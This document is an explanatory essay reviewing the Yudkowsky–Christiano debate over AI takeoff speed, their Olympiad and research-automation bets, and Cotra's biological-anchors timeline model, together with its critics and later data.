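| World output grows 10% in one year before AI ends the world | Very likely | Hard to achieve, but possible | Yudkowsky can win only when the world is about to end |
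| Income from Codex, OpenAI's new coding model | Starts below $10 million a year, then doubles yearly | Neither five years of stagnation nor a huge leap would surprise him | He had no forecast to bet on |
| Shares in the chip designer Nvidia | Do worse than those of TSMC, which makes its chips | None | Christiano was betting against the market alone |

Yudkowsky thought the future was hard to predict until a threshold, after which nobody would survive for long. He gave probability to a wide range of outcomes before that threshold, so his view seldom contradicted Christiano's forecasts outright. Christiano made more definite forecasts and so ran more risk of being wrong. He was badly wrong about Nvidia, whose shares rose several times as much as TSMC's over the next four years. But this is little evidence about takeoff, because he was predicting one company's profit margin.

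### The Olympiad prediction

In the comments under the "Takeoff Speeds" log, Yudkowsky and Christiano found a testable disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly six-problem contest for secondary-school students. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2024 at about 1%. He raised his estimates after looking through old papers and noticing that solving four problems was sometimes enough for gold. For the contests from 2022 to 2025, he settled on "Maybe I'll go 8% on 'gets gold' instead of 'solves hardest problem'". He gave 4% to the claim that "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem" in one of those years. Yudkowsky stood by a ">16% probability of the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

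Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems in 2024, reaching silver. Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI announced a gold-level result in July 2025, achieved in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind also reached gold. Both solved five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the gold threshold, so Yudkowsky won the bet. According to a reader's comment under Christiano's post on the terms, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he confirmed the outcome when a prediction market on the question paid out.

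He had worked out beforehand what this would be worth. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability, so it doubles the odds in his favour:

16% / 8% = 2, or one bit of evidence

If this were the only evidence and the odds fairly reflected each model, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky's model twice as much as Christiano's. Neither condition holds. Both men had thought gold unlikely, and neither had studied the question for long. Christiano also believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, so the result doesn't support Yudkowsky's theory in particular.

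Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He said it would rise less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Neither company's system solved problem 6 in 2025. DeepMind's system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but under Christiano's rule the hardest problem that year was problem 3, which the system failed to solve. Christiano had given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did.

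AI's best score at the International Mathematical Olympiad rose from 28 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. The 2025 result is startling given that Christiano, in 2021, thought even one gold by 2025 very unlikely. But the gain over the previous year was only one solved problem, which fits his expectation that AI would climb gradually through the human range on many tasks.

The method does not clearly support either man's view. OpenAI's researchers emphasised that they had not used a narrow technique made for mathematics. Their system was a language model trained to reason at length, so it descended from GPT-3, as Christiano would have expected. But Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that GPT-3 lacked a dial that could be turned up to make it more capable, in the way that a game-playing program improves by searching deeper. Reasoning models have such a dial, because they often do better when given more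 time to think.

### AI research done by AI

Contest mathematics is only indirectly relevant to takeoff. Christiano's forecast of a doubling in the speed of AI research is more relevant.

Christiano's forecast required AI to double the output of the entire field, with all the real bottlenecks included, so a faster pace at one company or on one kind of task would not count. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if human gatekeepers, such as journal editors, became the bottleneck. Christiano answered that his forecast would then have failed, and that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up research and one day changed their minds.

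The two also disagreed about how much of this would happen before the end of the world. Christiano expected AI to automate research in stages before then. When he first raised the idea of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the world ends. Partial automation would not contradict Yudkowsky, though, since he allowed for useful prototypes before the one that crossed the threshold.

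The test from 2018 remains undecided, because world output is growing far more slowly than 19% a year, the rate at which it would double in four years. Christiano might lose it even if he is right about research. He had imagined AI spreading through the economy over decades, and told Yudkowsky that he would count his prediction as wrong if "all hell" broke loose as early as 2025, meaning a civilisation enclosing its star to collect energy. If research now accelerates on the schedule he sketched, with each doubling of speed taking half as long as the last, output may not complete a four-year doubling before it starts doubling within a year.

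## Biological anchors, argued from a quantitative model

### How the forecast works

Cotra estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI. She could extrapolate prices, budgets and algorithms from past trends, but she had to guess how much computation training would take, because nobody had trained such a system. She based the guess on six quantities from biology, her biological anchors.

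The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for about a billion seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, a few times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median for this anchor was about ten thousand times higher, because she expected engineers to need much more computation than a child does. The evolution anchor is all the computation done by animal nervous systems since the first neurons appeared.

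Three more anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. The training then costs

FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Cotra called the middle term the horizon length, meaning how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well. Yudkowsky quoted her figures as 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ examples. With those numbers, training takes 10³¹ FLOP if each example lasts 100 seconds and 10³⁶ if each lasts four months. The genome anchor assumes a much smaller network, with one parameter for each byte of the human genome (about 750 million), but examples that last for years.

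| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight | Requirement halves every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to adulthood | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years |
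| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years |
| Evolution | Computation of all animals since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, wrote in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue that Cotra gave about a 50% chance overall that 10³⁵ FLOP would be enough. That is about 300 billion times the computation used to train GPT-3.

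She then projected three trends. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of US output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would reduce the computation required at the rates in the last column, up to a total reduction of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

A rough calculation for 2050 shows how these combine. One per cent of US output would be about $500 billion. A dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and after twelve halvings of the price it would buy 4 × 10²⁰. Multiplying by a thousandfold gain from algorithms gives the effective compute:

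5 × 10¹¹ dollars × 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar × 1,000 = 2 × 10³⁵ effective FLOP

This is slightly more than the median requirement, so the median date falls near 2050. When Cotra released the model in 2020 with a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that many of the inputs were poorly constrained.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky did not think better inputs would help. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, and that only the first has a usable graph. He compared the problem to forecasting from his joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing what IQ it takes today.

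Yudkowsky argued that biology cannot supply the missing number, because an AI would use computation completely differently from a brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody infers that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He thought the argument from computation sounds better only because people know less about how brains and future AIs compute.

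Yudkowsky presented Cotra's forecast as the latest in a series of failures. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain does about 10¹³ operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but according to Yudkowsky, Moravec had expected strong AI to arrive at about the same time. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, estimated that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Around 2006, someone on the internet added up the computation of all the brains in evolutionary history, got about 10⁴³ operations and concluded that AGI was far away. Yudkowsky considered this an obvious overestimate even then, since people would surely find a method that took less computation than repeating evolution.

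He also expected developers to find something cheaper than Cotra's enormous training runs. He thought that if AGI arrived in 2040, it would come by a route she could not have described in 2020. Developers might reach it with familiar methods if it arrived in 2025, but her forecast would then be wrong anyway.

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy objected that an estimate that is predictably too high is still informative, because it limits how late the date can be. Yudkowsky conceded that this was partly fair. He restated his position as two separate claims, that the anchors provide almost no evidence about the date and that 2050 was too late given his own view of AI. He would not name a year, but acknowledged that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050.

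### Karnofsky's upper bound

Karnofsky defended the forecast mainly as a soft upper bound on AI timelines. Cotra had estimated when it would become affordable to train an enormous neural network with deep learning methods like those of 2020. By then, somebody could do that or take any cheaper route, including a kind of AI that nobody had yet thought of. The model therefore does not assume that developers will reach AGI through deep learning. Karnofsky had already argued for this reading in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method.

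Cotra used the result as a rough central estimate. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates such as 2025, because a lack of data or testing could delay even a project that could afford the computation. She thought it understated the chance by late dates such as 2075, because people would probably have found another route by then.

This kind of bound holds only if the compute-heavy route works. Yudkowsky doubted it would, because he expected a brain-sized GPT to stall and behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better" (GPT-4 did not yet exist). Karnofsky thought something close to GPT, combined with decades of new ideas and training environments, was a strong contender.

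Events have favoured Karnofsky. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the far more capable models released since then are still large neural networks. Nobody has tested Yudkowsky's guess exactly, because developers did more than enlarge GPT. They added reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and trained models to reason at length before answering. Many also adopted mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network at a time. Yudkowsky had mentioned these as an example of how training might get cheaper, though he did not expect them to succeed.

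Yudkowsky also objected when some people used the report to argue that, since he might be wrong, he should move his forecast towards Cotra's wider and apparently humbler distribution. He replied that a distribution with a median 50,000 years away would be wider still, but would imply about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Karnofsky agreed that anyone with independent reasons to expect AGI early need not change their mind because of the anchors.

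### Moravec and the thirty-year rule

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec, his main example. In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to catch up by 2030. He took Moravec to be predicting transformative effects between those dates. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, added that Moravec's later work treated cheap computing power as a precondition, after which researchers would still need time. Kokotajlo cited passages from the 1988 book in which Moravec expected a personal computer to match the brain in forty years and machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty.

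Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec may have revised his forecast between 1988 and 1998. But if the 1988 passages mean what they appear to, Moravec's forecast has not failed yet. Karnofsky thought it impressive even on Yudkowsky's reading. Most people in 1988 would have said human-level AI was nowhere close, and someone who now expects it around 2030 must regard a forecast of 2010 or 2020 as a fairly small miss.

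Yudkowsky's other historical argument was Platt's law, a remark by the writer Charles Platt that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years ahead. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and in 2020 Cotra's median forecast was 2050. Yudkowsky suspected that thirty years sounds reasonable to people, and that an adjustable input such as the rate of algorithmic progress had made it possible to get that answer from the model.

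Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that a line drawn through them would have predicted a later date than Cotra's. His own median was forty years away, and he knew people who had used the report and had medians of fifteen years or less. Fitting the law also doesn't make a forecast wrong. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, a thirty-year forecast made in the early 2000s will have been about right.

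### Hardware, algorithms and chess

Yudkowsky had a more specific objection to Cotra's treatment of algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computation a task needs every two or three years, then the algorithms of 2021 were only about fifty times as efficient as those of 2006. That would mean someone with the methods of 2006 and fifty times the computing power could have matched anything deep learning had achieved, which Yudkowsky thought plainly false.

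Shulman answered that computation still deserved the most attention because it had grown by many factors of ten, while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few. Studies that tried to separate their effects generally attributed more of the improvement to hardware. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, was not persuaded and asked whether any amount of computation would let a chatbot like Eliza, a simple program from the 1960s, compete with GPT-3.

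Xu replied that every algorithm has a range in which extra computation improves it, and beyond which more adds little. In Xu's view, a new algorithm mainly extends this range, so performance can keep rising as before. Kosoy found it suspicious that performance would follow the same smooth curve across very different algorithms. She also saw no reason to expect a brain-sized network trained by modern methods to perform like a brain.

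Chess program tests that Christiano commissioned show why the dispute is hard to settle. With modern software, a developer could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner used. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost well over 1,000 times less. Hardware therefore looks more important at the playing strength of 1995, but software looks more important at that of 2015, because the old programs can hardly reach that level even with much more computation.

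AGI is more like the second case. No system has reached it, so nobody knows whether the algorithms of 2020 could do so with any realistic amount of computation. If they could not, there is no meaningful figure for the computation AGI would have taken in 2020, which is the starting point of Cotra's model.

### How the inputs turned out

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander compared the forecast with later data. He found that Cotra had been fairly accurate about companies' spending and the price of computation. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress. She had assumed it would reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 1.3 each year, but the actual factor was about 3.

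Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a paper on how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot optimise directly for a task that no system can yet do. But even the paper's rate would have been much too low. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve far faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as AlexNet's.

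He puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7 times a year, where Cotra and her successor Tom Davidson had expected 3.6. Over twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's median requirement, the difference is about a decade:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 21.6 years

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 11.7 years

The figure of 3.6 is doubtful, because Alexander also gives it as the measured growth of physical computation alone. He relied on John Crox's *Takeoff Speeds Update* (2025), which gives an expected rate of about 2.5 and a measured rate of 12. Those rates correspond to 30 and 11 years. Crox was examining Davidson's 2023 model, which extended Cotra's by including AI's own contribution to research. Under the model's original settings, physical computation roughly doubled each year, but it actually grew four- or fivefold. In Davidson's version, therefore, the error about physical computation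 was about as large as the error about algorithms.

Faster growth also accounts for only part of the change in the date. In Davidson's model, it moves the automation of the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached 2030 by also cutting the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP. He estimated that the AI of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and calculated from there how much more computation full automation would take. Alexander attributes the 2030 result to the new growth figures alone, but it also depends on the lower training requirement, a number Yudkowsky had said nobody could know.

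Soon after Cotra's report appeared, Kokotajlo adjusted its inputs to match his own views, and he remembers getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky later objected that if the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster's intuition comes before the model. Kokotajlo said that working through the model had changed his intuitions. Both could be right, since readers can use the model to see which assumptions lead to which date, but not to decide which assumptions to choose.

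Cotra correctly predicted that larger training runs would keep producing better AI and that progress would be regular enough to measure. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late an estimate, and that growing knowledge would lower the cost of AI faster than she assumed. He also expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, but Alexander sees no such shift.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes this, arguing that reasoning models are the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with little more than twice the computation used for GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. Much of the improvement came from letting models compute for longer while answering, which Cotra had not modelled. A commenter replied that such answers soon become more expensive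 than hiring people, so the change does not greatly alter the long-run trend.

The same essay objects to Cotra's averaging of the anchors. Averaging reduces error when each estimate is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but it doesn't help when the estimates are unrelated to that quantity. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the whole procedure had become disconnected from reality. Alexander answers that the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

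### Later forecasts

Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noted that she attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. He suspected that social pressure had shaped the original date, since she could have made the same changes in 2020. Alexander thought this less likely after looking into it, because the AlexNet paper was almost the only study of algorithmic progress she could have used.

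In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten put the range of current forecasts at the late 2020s to the 2040s. The later dates came mainly from people who expect the present approach to AI to fail. The dates are hard to compare because forecasters define the event differently. Cotra's are for transformative AI, while Crox's 2030 forecast is for AI that could do every task people were paid to do in 2020, at a competitive cost and with up to a year to build the necessary tools.
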